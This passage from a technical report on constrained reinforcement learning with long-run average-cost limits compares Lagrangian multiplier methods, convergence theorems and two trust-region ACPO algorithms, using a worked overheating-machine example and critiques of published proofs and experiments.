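| PID control (Stooke and colleagues) | Undiscounted cost per episode | Deep networks on simulated robots |
| Multiplier network (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) | Discounted, in every state | Convergence proof and deep-network tests |
| Smoothed multiplier (Yu, Song and colleagues) | Discounted in theory, mean-cost budgets in tests | Tabular proof and deep-network tests |
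| Multiplier in the state (Calvo-Fullana and colleagues) | Long-run average | Proof and a test with a kernel policy |
| Cost tally in the state (Yu, Bae and Lee) | Long-run average | Tabular proof |
| Largest-violation objective (Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues) | Long-run average, uncertain dynamics | Proof |

The fixes designed for average costs are therefore the ones that have not been tested with deep networks. Agnihotri and colleagues did, however, run ordinary Lagrangian baselines on average costs, which the section on trust-region updates covers.

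### How sensitive multipliers are in practice

The documentation of the software library OmniSafe, *Lagrangian Methods*, warns that a large initial λ or learning rate can lead to low reward, and that a small initial λ or learning rate can lead to violations. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this sensitivity in 2,480 training runs. They trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym. They compared the best fixed multiplier for each cost limit with dual ascent and PID control, using ten random seeds and 35 million steps per run. The table gives the mean costs on the four navigation tasks.

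| Task | Cost limit | Best fixed λ | Dual ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| Goal | 10 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 27.5 |
| Button | 10 | 11.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| Push | 10 | 11.9 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| Circle | 25 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Goal | 25 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| Button | 25 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| Push | 25 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 20.4 |

Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best and that the ranking depends on the limit. On these tasks, though, dual ascent controlled the cost most reliably. It never exceeded a limit by more than 7%, while PID exceeded half of the limits, once by a factor of nearly three. The PID runs used proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term, whereas Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. PID's poor results may therefore be due more to the gains than to the method.

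The reported costs are averages over the last 5% of training. We can't tell from them whether the final network meets the limit, because dual ascent can have the right average over many rounds while every individual policy is wrong, as in the machine example.

The sensitivity to λ depends on the shape of the trade-off between reward and cost. Spoor and colleagues plot the best reward at each cost and find that the curve's slope varies between tasks and along a single curve. The slope at each cost is the optimal multiplier for that cost. A small error in λ causes a small error in cost where the curve bends, but where the curve is straight, as it is everywhere for the machine, even a tiny error moves the policy from one end of the segment to the other.

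### Where multipliers work well

In large problems, average cost often changes more gradually with λ than it does in the machine example. In a fleet of a hundred machines whose fast settings earn slightly different amounts, each machine switches from fast to slow at its own value of λ, so the fleet's average cost falls in a hundred small steps as λ rises. For any target between 0.2 and 0.5, some fixed multiplier then brings the fleet's average cost within 0.003 of the target, and the jumps that prevent dual ascent from settling become too small to matter.

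SAC's entropy bonus, which rewards random actions, also helps. Yu, Song and colleagues note that it can smooth the dual function. If the machine's operator receives an entropy bonus of weight 0.01 in Cool, there is exactly one best policy for each multiplier. At λ = 0.683, that policy runs fast with probability 5/21, which is the constrained optimum. Dual ascent with η = 0.1 and full best responses now converges, and near the solution the error in λ shrinks by about a third each round. The bonus does no harm here because the optimal policy is already random. Elsewhere it can make the policy random in states where one action is clearly best, so its weight has to stay small.

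Multipliers are also easy to add to existing algorithms, since they need only a cost critic and one extra number. Stooke and colleagues cite an earlier Safety Gym comparison in which simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO without its computationally intensive search for a feasible update. Convergence guarantees also exist for average costs with neural critics, for example in *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), which the next section examines.

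## What the convergence theorems for multiplier methods guarantee

A multiplier can swing around its correct value for as long as training lasts, yet several multiplier methods have convergence theorems. Both can be true because the theorems bound totals over the whole training run. Over T steps, these totals are

regret = Σ (J* − r_t) and violation = Σ (c_t − l),

where J* is the best feasible average reward. If a total grows more slowly than T, its average per step shrinks to zero. Regret of order √T, for example, means that the average reward falls short of J* by about 1/√T. The orders leave out constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal below. Even without a constraint, no method can guarantee a faster rate than 1/√T per step for every process.

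### Tabular methods

For ergodic processes, Chen, Jain and Luo prove that over T steps, regret is of order √T and constraint violation is bounded by a constant. An earlier method by Singh and colleagues had bounds of order T^(2/3) for both. Chen, Jain and Luo's algorithm runs one policy for a long episode, then updates the policy and the multiplier. It leaves the start of each episode out of its cost estimate because the starting state still affects the costs there.

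The violation stays constant because the algorithm targets a slightly lower threshold, l − ε, with ε of order 1/√T. Staying ε below the original threshold at each step adds up to a margin of about √T over the run, which offsets the excess cost incurred during learning. The lower threshold also reduces reward. In the machine example, the loss is 2ε/3 per step, which also adds up to about √T.

The constant in the bound can be very large. It contains the fifth power of the mixing time, the cube of the hitting time (the inverse of the smallest long-run share of any state under any policy) and the inverse square of the slack. By the paper's definitions, the machine's mixing time is 742 steps and its hitting time is 5, so the constant is about 6 × 10^18, ignoring logarithms. The violation can't exceed 0.7 per step, so the bound is vacuous for any run shorter than 6 × 10^18 steps. In a run of a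 billion steps, each episode would last 53 million steps, so the multiplier would change fewer than 20 times.

Weakly communicating processes are harder because some policies may never mix. Chen, Jain and Luo split a run of T steps into episodes of H steps and solve a linear program for each one. Treating an endless task as a series of finite ones adds a fixed amount to the regret and constraint violation per episode, or about T/H in total. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities add about √(HT). The two terms balance at H = T^(1/3), which gives regret and violation of order T^(2/3).

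To allow for the finite episodes, the linear program adds the span of the cost bias to each episode's allowance. For the machine's optimal policy, that span is 350. An episode of H steps can have a cost of at most H, so the allowance, 0.3H + 350, only restricts the policy when H is more than 500. Under the paper's formula for H, episodes are that long only if the run lasts a billion steps, so the constraint has no effect in shorter runs.

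A second version of the algorithm reaches √T by also limiting the spans of the value functions, but nobody knows how to solve the resulting nonconvex problem efficiently. In September 2026, Yu, Bae and Lee published the first efficient √T method for weakly communicating tabular processes. They explain that multiplier methods had fallen short of √T because each change in the multiplier changes the reward used for planning, and therefore every value function. In an earlier method by Yu, Baek and Lee, which updates the multiplier once per episode, this adds a term of order √(HT). Tracking past costs in the state instead avoids that term. The earlier method has bounds of order T^(2/3), down from T^(3/4), for processes whose transition probabilities are linear in known features.

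Yu, Bae and Lee also compared the methods on a small chain of states over 32,000 steps. Their own method's regret and violation grew more slowly than T. Chen, Jain and Luo's linear-programming method collected more reward than the best feasible policy, but its violation grew in proportion to T, as would be expected if the extra allowance were still too large at 32,000 steps.

### General policies

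Tabular methods don't apply to a neural actor. Bai and colleagues gave the first bounds for general parameterized policies under average cost constraints, with regret and constraint violation of order T^(4/5), or T^(−1/5) per step. Their earlier unconstrained method had per-step regret of order T^(−1/4). They note that gaps between constrained and unconstrained bounds are common in this literature. For model-free tabular methods, the best total regret bounds they cite are of order T^(1/2) without a constraint and T^(5/6) with one.

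Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, attribute the gap to the multiplier's step size, β. The multiplier takes too long to correct a violation if β is too small, and disturbs the policy updates if β is too large. After K updates, the bound contains both β and 1/(βK), so it can't be better than 1/√K, which is reached at β = 1/√K. Reaching 1/√T therefore requires almost as many updates as steps, which leaves very little data for each update.

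Xu and colleagues achieve this with a linear critic, which computes values as a weighted sum of fixed features. If the designer knows the mixing time τ, each update needs on the order of τ² inner iterations, regardless of T, and the bound is T^(−1/2) plus leftover approximation error. The machine's mixing time is 465 steps (see the background section), so τ² is about 216,000 and a run of 10 million steps allows about 46 updates.

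If the designer doesn't know the mixing time, the rate becomes T^(−1/2+ε) for any chosen ε > 0, but only once T exceeds about τ^(2/ε). With ε = 0.1, the machine would need about 10^53 steps before this rate applied. With ε = 0.4, it would need only about 2 × 10^13, but the rate would be T^(−0.1), which is still 0.05 after that many steps. Not knowing the mixing time is therefore prohibitive for this machine, even though it changes the exponent only by ε.

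Satheesh, Barman and colleagues (2026) replace the linear critic with a multi-layer network and prove a rate of T^(−1/4). The table shows how many steps it would take to reach a bound of 0.01 at each rate if every constant were 1.

| Result | Setting | Rate per step | Steps for a bound of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Ergodic, tabular | T^(−1/2) for reward | 10,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | Weakly communicating, tabular, efficient version | T^(−1/3) | 1 million |
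| Bai and colleagues | Ergodic, general policy | T^(−1/5) | 10 billion |
| Xu and colleagues | Ergodic, general policy, linear critic, known mixing time | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Satheesh and colleagues | Ergodic, general policy, neural critic | T^(−1/4) | 100 million |

### The 2026 algorithm, step by step

Satheesh and colleagues' algorithm has an outer loop of K rounds, each with two inner loops of H iterations. Both K and H are of order √T. In this report's signs, each round goes as follows:

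1. Reset the reward critic and the cost critic to their initial random weights, and set both average estimates to zero.
2. For H iterations, collect a short sample, then adjust the averages and the critics to reduce the error in the Bellman equation. If a critic's weights have moved more than a distance R from their initial values, pull them back to that distance.
3. For another H iterations, use the critics to estimate two natural gradients, ω_r for reward and ω_c for cost.
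4. Move the policy's weights by α · (ω_r − λ·ω_c).
5. Replace λ with λ + β · (Ĵ_c − l), clipped to the range from 0 to 2/δ, where δ is the slack of some strictly feasible policy.

A natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the action probabilities. Suppose a single weight sets the machine's probability of running fast through a sigmoid function. The ordinary gradient almost vanishes when that probability is near 0 or 1, whereas the natural gradient is the advantage of fast minus the advantage of slow. At the optimal policy, this difference is 0.35 for reward and 0.525 for cost, so the two cancel when the cost is multiplied by λ = 2/3. Inverting the matrix would take a lot of computation for a large network, so the program finds the natural gradient by solving an equivalent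 quadratic problem in small steps.

The clipping in the last step stops noise from driving the multiplier arbitrarily high. The Slater condition guarantees that the correct multiplier lies within the clipping range if δ is no larger than the true slack.

### Multi-Level Monte Carlo

A short sample gives a biased picture of the long run. Earlier methods dealt with this by keeping only one step in every τ, which wastes data and requires knowing the mixing time. Xu and colleagues and Satheesh and colleagues both use Multi-Level Monte Carlo instead, which picks the sample length at random. To estimate an average cost:

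1. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and let P be the number of tosses.
2. Run the policy for 2^P steps. If that exceeds a cap, T_max, run one step and return its cost.
3. Otherwise return the first cost plus 2^P times the difference between the mean of all 2^P costs and the mean of the first half.

The factor 2^P cancels the probability of drawing that length, 2^(−P), so the expected result is the first cost, plus the change in the mean from one step to two, plus the change from two to four, and so on. The intermediate means cancel, leaving the expected mean over T_max steps. The average sample has only about log₂(T_max) steps.

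With a cap of 2^20, or about a million steps, samples from the machine average 20 steps. Under the optimal policy, starting from Cool, the bias is −0.0001, but the estimates are noisy, with a standard deviation of about 37 for an average cost of 0.3. About 99% of them are exactly zero because the machine doesn't overheat during the sample, while a few long samples receive very large weights. Averaging many estimates reduces the noise, but for the same total number of steps, the standard error is still about 14 times that of one long run. The algorithm applies the method to the update directions for the critics and natural gradients, and relies on small step sizes to average out the noise.

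The theorem also depends on the mixing time τ. The bound on the squared error of the natural gradient contains the term τ³/H. For the machine, τ³ is about 100 million, so the term falls below 1 only when H exceeds 100 million. Since H is about √T, that takes at least 10^16 steps. The critic's prescribed step size also depends on a constant that the proof ties to the spectral gap, the rate at which the slowest deviation from the stationary distribution fades. A designer who doesn't know how slowly the process mixes can't calculate that step size.

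### Critics near their initial weights

Neural networks are hard to analyze because their outputs depend on the weights in a nonlinear way. If a network is very wide, though, training can fit the data while moving each weight only slightly, and the output is then almost linear in the change of weights:

Q(s, a; w) ≈ Q(s, a; w₀) + ∇Q(s, a; w₀) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ are the initial weights. This is the neural tangent kernel regime. Pulling the weights back to within a distance R keeps the critic there, so the proof can treat it as a linear critic with a huge number of random features. Satheesh and colleagues concede that this limits the network's ability to learn features of its own, which is a main reason for using deep networks.

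The pull-back also causes the slower rate. Xu and colleagues can use a sharp bound on the critic's bias, which stays small even with short inner loops. Because of the pull-back, Satheesh and colleagues have to use the critic's mean squared error, which includes noise and shrinks only as 1/H. They need long inner loops, so they can make only about √T updates, which limits the rate to T^(−1/4). *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) claims in its title an order-optimal rate for neural critics, which would be T^(−1/2).

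### How the assumptions compare with practice

The clearest mismatch is in network width. The bound includes a term of order m^(−1/4), where m is the number of units per layer. For 256 units, this term is 0.25, nearly as large as the machine's threshold. For the term to shrink as fast as T^(−1/4), m has to grow in proportion to T. After 10 million steps, two such layers would be connected by 10^14 weights, while the larger network that Rojas and Lee trained on Breakout had 6.7 million in total.

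Two more terms don't shrink, however long the run. One depends on how well the policy network can follow the natural gradient, and the other on how well the critic can represent the true values. Satheesh and colleagues expect the policy term to be negligible for rich neural policies, but their proof multiplies the critic's root-mean-square error by the mixing time. In the machine example, the bias function spans 350 under the optimal policy, so a typical critic error of 1 would be excellent. That error would still add several hundred to a bound on an average cost that can't exceed 1.

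The proofs also require the Fisher matrix to have no eigenvalue near zero. This fails for a network with an ordinary softmax output and a bias for each action. Adding the same constant to every bias leaves the policy unchanged, so the matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. The tabular softmax policy, which Satheesh and colleagues give as an example with no leftover policy error, has the same problem. Removing the redundant parameter helps, but the smallest eigenvalue still approaches zero as the policy becomes deterministic. Gaussian policies for continuous actions can satisfy the assumption.

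Having to know the slack δ is less of a problem. A low guess is safe but loosens the bound. If the guess is too high, the cap on λ may fall below the correct multiplier, and training could then settle on an infeasible policy.

Assuming ergodicity under every policy excludes robots that can break permanently, as Satheesh and colleagues acknowledge. Some recent work relaxes this assumption. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) proves √T regret without constraints for unichain processes, which can have fixed cycles and states that a run eventually leaves for good. Earlier proofs estimated gradients from short trajectories, which Ganesh and Aggarwal say isn't viable when the process may be slow to approach its stationary distribution. According to Yu, Bae and Lee, Satheesh and Aggarwal (2026) obtain the same √T rate with constraints,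 apart from approximation error. That result uses a linear critic and assumes a uniform bound on hitting times. Neural critics for unichain processes remain an open problem.

Satheesh and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear whether the algorithm works well when these assumptions fail. Convergence bounds are often far more pessimistic than actual performance, but they aren't evidence that an ordinary PPO-Lagrangian program, with a narrow network and a critic that keeps learning across updates, will meet its threshold.

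### Why violations cancel

The violation in these theorems is a signed sum, so costs below the limit at one time offset costs above it at another. In dual ascent's three-round cycle on the machine, the excess costs are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. These sum to zero, so the method satisfies even the strictest bound on signed violation. If we count only the positive excesses, the total violation grows linearly with the length of training, by 0.2 every three rounds.

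*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls the signed sum soft violation and the positive-only sum hard violation. Slow growth in hard violation guarantees slow growth in soft violation, but the reverse is false. The positive-only sum has to use each policy's expected cost, because a sum over single-step costs would count violations even for the machine's optimal policy, which incurs a cost of 1 in 30% of steps and 0 in the rest.

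Soft violation suits a system that learns while it operates, such as a radio with a power budget, because costs incurred during learning count toward the same long-run average. It is less useful when a designer trains in a simulator and then deploys one policy, because staying under the limit in the simulator does not offset exceeding it after deployment.

### The last policy

Satheesh and colleagues bound the average of J_c − l over all K policies, in expectation over repeated training runs. This bound implies little about the last policy in any one run. A designer could pick one of the K policies at random, and its expected cost would satisfy the bound. For the machine, though, this random choice is the coin toss from the exact solution, which exceeds the threshold in a third of runs.

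Convergence theorems for the last policy usually cover methods that add regularization, such as an entropy bonus. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyzes a regularized dual function, whose slope is the excess cost of the best policy under regularization. The regularization has to fade during training or it will distort the final policy, but fading it slows convergence.

For tasks with episodes of fixed length, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) bounds both regret and violation by about K^0.93 over K episodes, without letting negative terms cancel positive ones. If every constant in the bound were 1, guaranteeing an average violation of 0.01 would take 10^28 episodes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) tightens the constraint threshold by a margin that shrinks during training. The violation, measured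 the same way, is nearly constant, but the regret over T episodes is of order T^(5/6).

*Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2026) proves that, if the parameterized class can represent every policy, the last policy is within ε of optimal and within ε of meeting the cost threshold after about ε^(−4) samples. The error therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4) in the number of samples T. All fifteen average-reward results in the comparison by Yu, Bae and Lee bound cumulative totals rather than the error of the last policy.

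### The price of strict feasibility

A designer who needs a single policy that definitely meets the threshold can aim below it, but this requires more data. In Wei, Li and Yang's sample-complexity result, it requires 1/ζ² times as much, where ζ is the slack of the safest policy.

A rough calculation shows where the square comes from. With rewards between 0 and 1, lowering the threshold by x can reduce the best reward by as much as x/ζ. To lose no more than ε in reward, the designer can lower the threshold by only ε·ζ. The cost estimates must be accurate to within that margin, so the number of samples needed grows as 1/(ε·ζ)².

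For the machine with ε = 0.01, the bound is on the order of 16 million samples if the policy may exceed the threshold by 0.01, and 1.6 billion if it may not exceed it at all. The bound covers the worst process with the same slack. On the machine itself, lowering the threshold reduces reward by only 2/3 of a unit per unit of cost, compared with 20 units in the worst case for its reward scale.

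## Trust-region updates with an average cost constraint

Before each update, trust-region methods use the current policy's data to predict the average cost of nearby policies. They then move to the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the threshold. Multiplier methods instead respond to costs already measured, and their guarantees cover the average over training. CPO is a trust-region method for discounted costs. Two groups have adapted it to average costs, and both called the result ACPO.

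### From CPO to two ACPOs

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) listed CPO as unable to handle constraints on a mean cost in their comparison of methods, and left it out of their experiments as unsuitable. They argued that earlier work covered only constraints that satisfy the recursive Bellman equation, by which they meant discounted sums. But a long-run average also has a Bellman equation, the one for the bias function, and that is enough to train a cost critic.

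RCPO trains the actor on a discounted cost and adjusts the multiplier using the undiscounted mean. In tests on six simulated robots, average motor torque had to stay below 25% of the maximum. The final torques ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, and three of the six were slightly above the limit. RCPO's convergence proof assumes that every local minimum of the discounted cost also meets the constraint on the mean.

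Zhang and Ross answered the objection in an appendix to their 2021 paper on ATRPO. They replaced CPO's discounted advantages with average-cost ones, proved a bound on the resulting violation, and called the method average cost CPO (ACPO). They tested it on HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, with the robot's speed as the cost and a threshold of 2.0. Over 10 random seeds, the agents learned to move well while keeping their average speed near the threshold. Zhang and Ross compared ACPO only with unconstrained ATRPO, so we can't tell from this test whether it beats CPO. The test was also easy, because a robot's actions affect its speed almost at once and the average can be estimated well from a run of 1,000 steps.

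In July 2024, Agnihotri and colleagues presented a second algorithm called ACPO (average-constrained policy optimization) at ICML. They call it the first practical policy optimization algorithm for average-cost constraints and write that earlier average-reward methods can't incorporate constraints. They cite a 2020 preprint by Zhang and Ross instead of the 2021 paper, which includes the constrained version. Agnihotri repeats the claim in the 2025 thesis. The claim is wrong, since the 2021 paper's appendix already solves the same optimization problem with neural networks. The 2024 paper does add a new recovery step and much broader experiments.

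### One update

Both versions start by running the current policy, estimating its average cost, and estimating the reward and cost advantages with two critics. Let x be the change in the network's weights. The program needs four quantities:

- g_r, the gradient of the predicted average reward;
- g_c, the gradient of the predicted average cost;
- e, the measured average cost minus the threshold;
- H, the Fisher matrix from the section on convergence theorems.

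For a small enough x, the predicted reward and cost change almost linearly. The KL divergence between the old and new policies is zero at x = 0 and so is its gradient, so the leading term is quadratic. The update therefore solves

maximize g_r·x, subject to e + g_c·x ≤ 0 and ½·xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here δ is the cap on KL divergence, which Agnihotri and colleagues set to 0.0001.

A network has thousands of weights, but this problem comes down to finding two numbers. Let λ be the price of cost, as before, and ν the price of KL divergence. (The papers use λ for the second one.) The best step is

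x = (1/ν) · H⁻¹(g_r − λ·g_c),

and the two prices minimize the dual function

(q − 2λr + λ²s)/(2ν) − λe + νδ,

where q = g_rᵀH⁻¹g_r, r = g_rᵀH⁻¹g_c and s = g_cᵀH⁻¹g_c. With one constraint, the solution has a closed form. If both limits bind, for example, then

λ = (r + νe)/s and ν² = (q − r²/s)/(2δ − e²/s).

In all three papers, the last term of the dual is printed at half its correct size, so using the formula as printed would solve the problem for half the intended KL cap. To avoid inverting H, the program uses the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of H with vectors. Agnihotri and colleagues run at most 10 iterations of it.

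Suppose the machine's policy has a single weight, the log-odds of running fast in Cool. A policy that runs fast with probability 0.1 has an average cost of 0.245, well under the threshold of 0.3. The cost constraint doesn't bind, so λ = 0 and the step uses the whole KL allowance. This step raises the average cost by only 0.0021. With exact estimates, the policy needs about 23 such updates to reach the threshold.

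Close to the threshold, the cost constraint limits the step size. If the average cost is 0.299, the update raises it by 0.001, to the threshold, and leaves most of the KL allowance unused. The multiplier jumps from 0 to 2/3, the optimal value from the exact solution. With a single weight, there is nothing else to improve, but a larger network could use the remaining allowance to raise the reward without raising the predicted cost.

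This avoids the overshoot of dual ascent, which builds up its multiplier over many rounds. Achiam and colleagues, who emphasize this difference, compared CPO with dual ascent on robots that had to run in a circle or collect apples, using the same kind of trust region for both methods. CPO brought the cost almost directly to its limit, while dual ascent often corrected too much or too little. Starting dual ascent with a multiplier of 1,000 kept the costs down but could greatly reduce the reward. These tests used discounted costs, and later comparisons on Safety Gym were less favorable to CPO, as discussed in the section on multipliers.

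### What happens when the cost estimate is noisy

Recomputing the multiplier at each update has a drawback that dual ascent doesn't share. One update can lower the predicted cost by at most √(2δs), which is 0.0026 at the machine's optimal policy, where s is 0.035. The 2024 experiments used batches of 2,500 steps. For the machine, a cost estimate from a batch that size has a standard error of about 0.22, some eighty times the largest reduction one update can make.

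Suppose that every batch starts in Cool and the advantages are exact. Under the optimal policy, the measured cost is more than 0.0026 below the threshold in about 62% of batches, so the program sets λ to zero and takes a full step toward faster running. In about 38%, the cost is above the threshold by more than the same margin, and the program takes a full recovery step in the opposite direction. The cost falls within 0.0026 of the threshold in fewer than 1% of batches, so the intermediate multipliers that make the method attractive almost never occur.

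The policy then drifts toward faster running until high and low measurements are equally common. For the machine, that happens at a true average cost of about 0.37. If each batch continues from the last one instead of restarting in Cool, the policy settles near 0.33, which still exceeds the threshold. This happens because the program responds only to the sign of the measured excess, and the measured costs are skewed, with most batches below the mean and a few far above it.

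Dual ascent uses the same noisy batches but adds up the excesses, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A trust-region method could get a similar benefit by averaging the measured cost over several batches before computing e, though this would add a delay. The problem is also smaller on tasks that mix faster than the machine.

Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety margin for a related reason, the errors in their approximations. In most of their tests, they increase each step's cost by a learned estimate of the chance that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. This raises the constrained cost above the true cost and warns the agent earlier than a cost that appears only after the harm is done. The added cost almost entirely offset CPO's violations, though CPO came close to meeting the constraint without it.

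### Recovery steps and the line search

If the measured excess is larger than √(2δs), no policy inside the trust region can bring the predicted cost down to the threshold. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces the cost fastest:

x = −√(2δ) · H⁻¹g_c/√s.

Recovery can be slow with a small KL cap. A policy that runs the machine fast 90% of the time has an average cost of 0.48. Even with exact estimates, this policy needs about 80 recovery steps to return to the threshold, or about 200,000 environment steps at 2,500 per batch.

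The 2024 version mixes in the reward gradient:

x = −√(2δ) · [t·H⁻¹g_c/√s + (1 − t)·H⁻¹g_r/√q],

with t between 0 and 1. Setting t = 1 gives CPO's rule. Agnihotri and colleagues explain the new term as a way to keep the recovered policy close to the current one in reward. But the minus sign means that the step moves against the reward gradient, so the term pushes the reward down.

Let ρ = r/√(qs), a correlation between the two gradients that lies between −1 and 1. To first order, the recovery step reduces cost by √(2δs)·(t + (1 − t)ρ) and reward by √(2δq)·(tρ + 1 − t). Unless ρ = 1, lowering t below 1 makes the step reduce cost less and lose more reward. With ρ = 0 and t = 0.75, for example, the step achieves three quarters of the possible cost reduction and loses reward that CPO's rule would keep.

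Elsewhere the paper gives a different reason, that lowering the reward is bound to lower the violation in these environments. That holds for the machine, where ρ = 1 and every t gives the same step. Mixing could also help if the cost gradient is very noisy and the reward gradient happens to point the same way. However, the paper's conclusions about t are inconsistent. It reports in a single sentence that t = 1 doesn't give the best performance and that t = 0.75 and t = 1 are the best values across all tasks. The listed settings use t = 0.75.

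After computing a step, the program runs a line search. If the new policy violates the constraints, the program shrinks the step by 25% and tries again, up to 10 times in the 2024 settings. If every attempt fails, it keeps the old policy. CPO runs this search after every update, but the 2024 pseudocode includes it only in the recovery branch, where it makes the least sense. The program enters that branch because no policy in the trust region has a low enough predicted cost, so no shortened version of the step can pass the test either. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would stay at the infeasible policy. CPO's pseudocode has the same problem. A working program needs a weaker test during recovery, such as accepting any step that lowers the predicted cost.

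Even outside recovery, the line search only rechecks predictions based on the old batch. It catches errors from treating the policy as linear in its weights, but it can't detect an inaccurate estimate of the average cost from that batch.

### How much violation the theory allows

Suppose an update satisfies the predicted cost constraint and the KL cap. Zhang and Ross prove that the new policy's true average cost is then at most

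l + (κ* − 1) · A_max · √(2δ).

κ* is again the largest Kemeny's constant of any policy. A_max is the largest mean absolute cost advantage in any state, with actions drawn from the new policy. CPO's matching bound has γ/(1 − γ)² where this one has κ* − 1.

At the machine's optimal policy, the cost advantage in Cool is 0.4 for fast and −0.125 for slow. Weighting the absolute values by 5/21 and 16/21 gives a mean of 0.19. With δ = 0.0001 and the policy's own κ − 1 = 350, the bound adds 350 × 0.19 × 0.0141 = 0.94 to the threshold. The theorem requires κ* instead, and with κ* − 1 = 400 the bound adds 1.08. The average cost can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information.

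Much of this looseness is avoidable. Zhang and Ross take the absolute value of each advantage before averaging, so the result stays large even when the policy hardly changes. Their earlier lemma averages first and then takes the absolute value. That average is zero at the old policy and stays small after a small update. For a step at the edge of the trust region, the result is about 0.004 instead of 0.19, and the bound then adds only about 0.02.

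| Quantity, for one full step from the machine's optimal policy | Size |
|---|---|
| Change in the true average cost | 0.0026 |
| Error of the predicted change | 0.00001 |
| Allowance with the tighter lemma | 0.02 |
| Allowance in Zhang and Ross's published bound | 1.08 |
| Standard error of the cost measured over 2,500 steps | 0.22 |

The tighter version is not a useful guarantee here because the program has to estimate the current average cost, and the bound doesn't cover the error in that estimate, which is far larger than the prediction error. The program also can't calculate either allowance during training, because κ* is unknown.

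The 2024 paper states a bound of the same form that also covers updates from an infeasible policy. It adds

√(2(δ + V_max)) · ν_c

to the threshold, where V_max depends on how far the current policy exceeds the threshold, and ν_c is the largest mean cost advantage multiplied by the mixing constant from the lemma shown earlier to be false. The proof has other problems:

- It analyzes a two-stage method that first improves the reward and then projects the policy back onto the constraint set. ACPO solves a single problem instead.
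- It replaces several quantities with approximations that hold only for small steps and small violations. It treats KL divergence as symmetric, for example, and drops one term as approximately zero. The theorem presents the result as an exact inequality.
- The lemma behind V_max multiplies the squared violation by 1/(2s), but the theorem leaves this factor out. For the machine at an average cost of 0.35, V_max is 0.034 in the lemma and 0.0025 in the theorem.
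- The half of the theorem about reward assumes that the current policy is feasible, because its KL divergence from itself is zero. A policy that breaks the cost constraint is not feasible, and that is the case V_max was meant to cover.

Repairing the mixing constant alone would therefore not rescue the theorem. For feasible starting policies, Zhang and Ross's result already gives a sound version.

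### The 2024 experiments

Agnihotri and colleagues tested ACPO on the Circle and Gather tasks and on two traffic simulations. They ran Circle and Gather with both a point mass and a four-legged "ant" robot.

| Task | Reward | Constraint | Reported result for ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Moving along a set circle | Keep the circle from getting too wide | Cost close to the threshold |
| Gather | Collecting green balls | Avoid red balls | Cost close to the threshold; 52.5% more reward than CPO for the point mass and 41.1% more for the ant |
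| Grid | Traffic flow through nine junctions | No more than 5 seconds of red light in a row | Reward similar to CPO's, with fewer violations, though some remained |
| Bottleneck | Vehicles passing a merge | Other vehicles slow for no more than 10 seconds | 7.9% more reward than CPO and fewer violations, though some remained |

They ran each method five times. The other baselines were PCPO, PPO, ATRPO and BVF-PPO. PCPO is a close variant of CPO that projects each policy back onto the constraint set, and BVF-PPO turns the constraint on total cost into constraints on individual states. ACPO earned 36.1% more reward than PCPO on Point-Gather and 61.5% more on Ant-Gather. On Grid, ACPO had high constraint violations early in training and settled later.

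The gains over CPO are large, but it's unclear how much of them comes from using an average cost. Agnihotri and colleagues ran CPO, PCPO and PPO with γ = 0.999, which gives an effective horizon of 1,000 steps. Each evaluation run also lasted 1,000 steps, so the discounted methods were already optimizing over roughly the period each run covered. An average-cost method has its main advantage over longer runs. The biggest gain came on Point-Gather, a task whose time horizon Achiam and colleagues describe as short.

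Another possible explanation is that γ = 0.999 made the baselines hard to train, as Wan and colleagues found for most of their combinations of task and algorithm. Giving CPO its best discount factor on each task, as Zhang and Ross did for TRPO, would show whether ACPO is better than a well-tuned discounted method. Easier training would still be an advantage of using averages, but it is separate from the advantage of enforcing the right constraint.

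The test can also miss violations. A run of 1,000 steps is too short to measure the average cost of a slow process like the machine. The evaluation also used a deterministic version of each policy, although training used a random one. If the machine's policy runs fast with probability 0.45, its true average cost is 0.37. A deterministic version would always take the most likely action in Cool, which is still slow, so its average cost would be 0.2 and it would pass. Removing the randomness has a less predictable effect on the Gaussian policies in these experiments, but the test still measures a different policy from the one constrained in training.

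The amount of training is also uncertain. The paper reports 100,000 steps, which would allow only 40 updates with batches of 2,500, but its learning curves cover tens of thousands of iterations. With the KL cap at 0.0001, 40 updates seems far too few to learn these tasks, so "steps" probably means something else.

### The fixed-weight baselines

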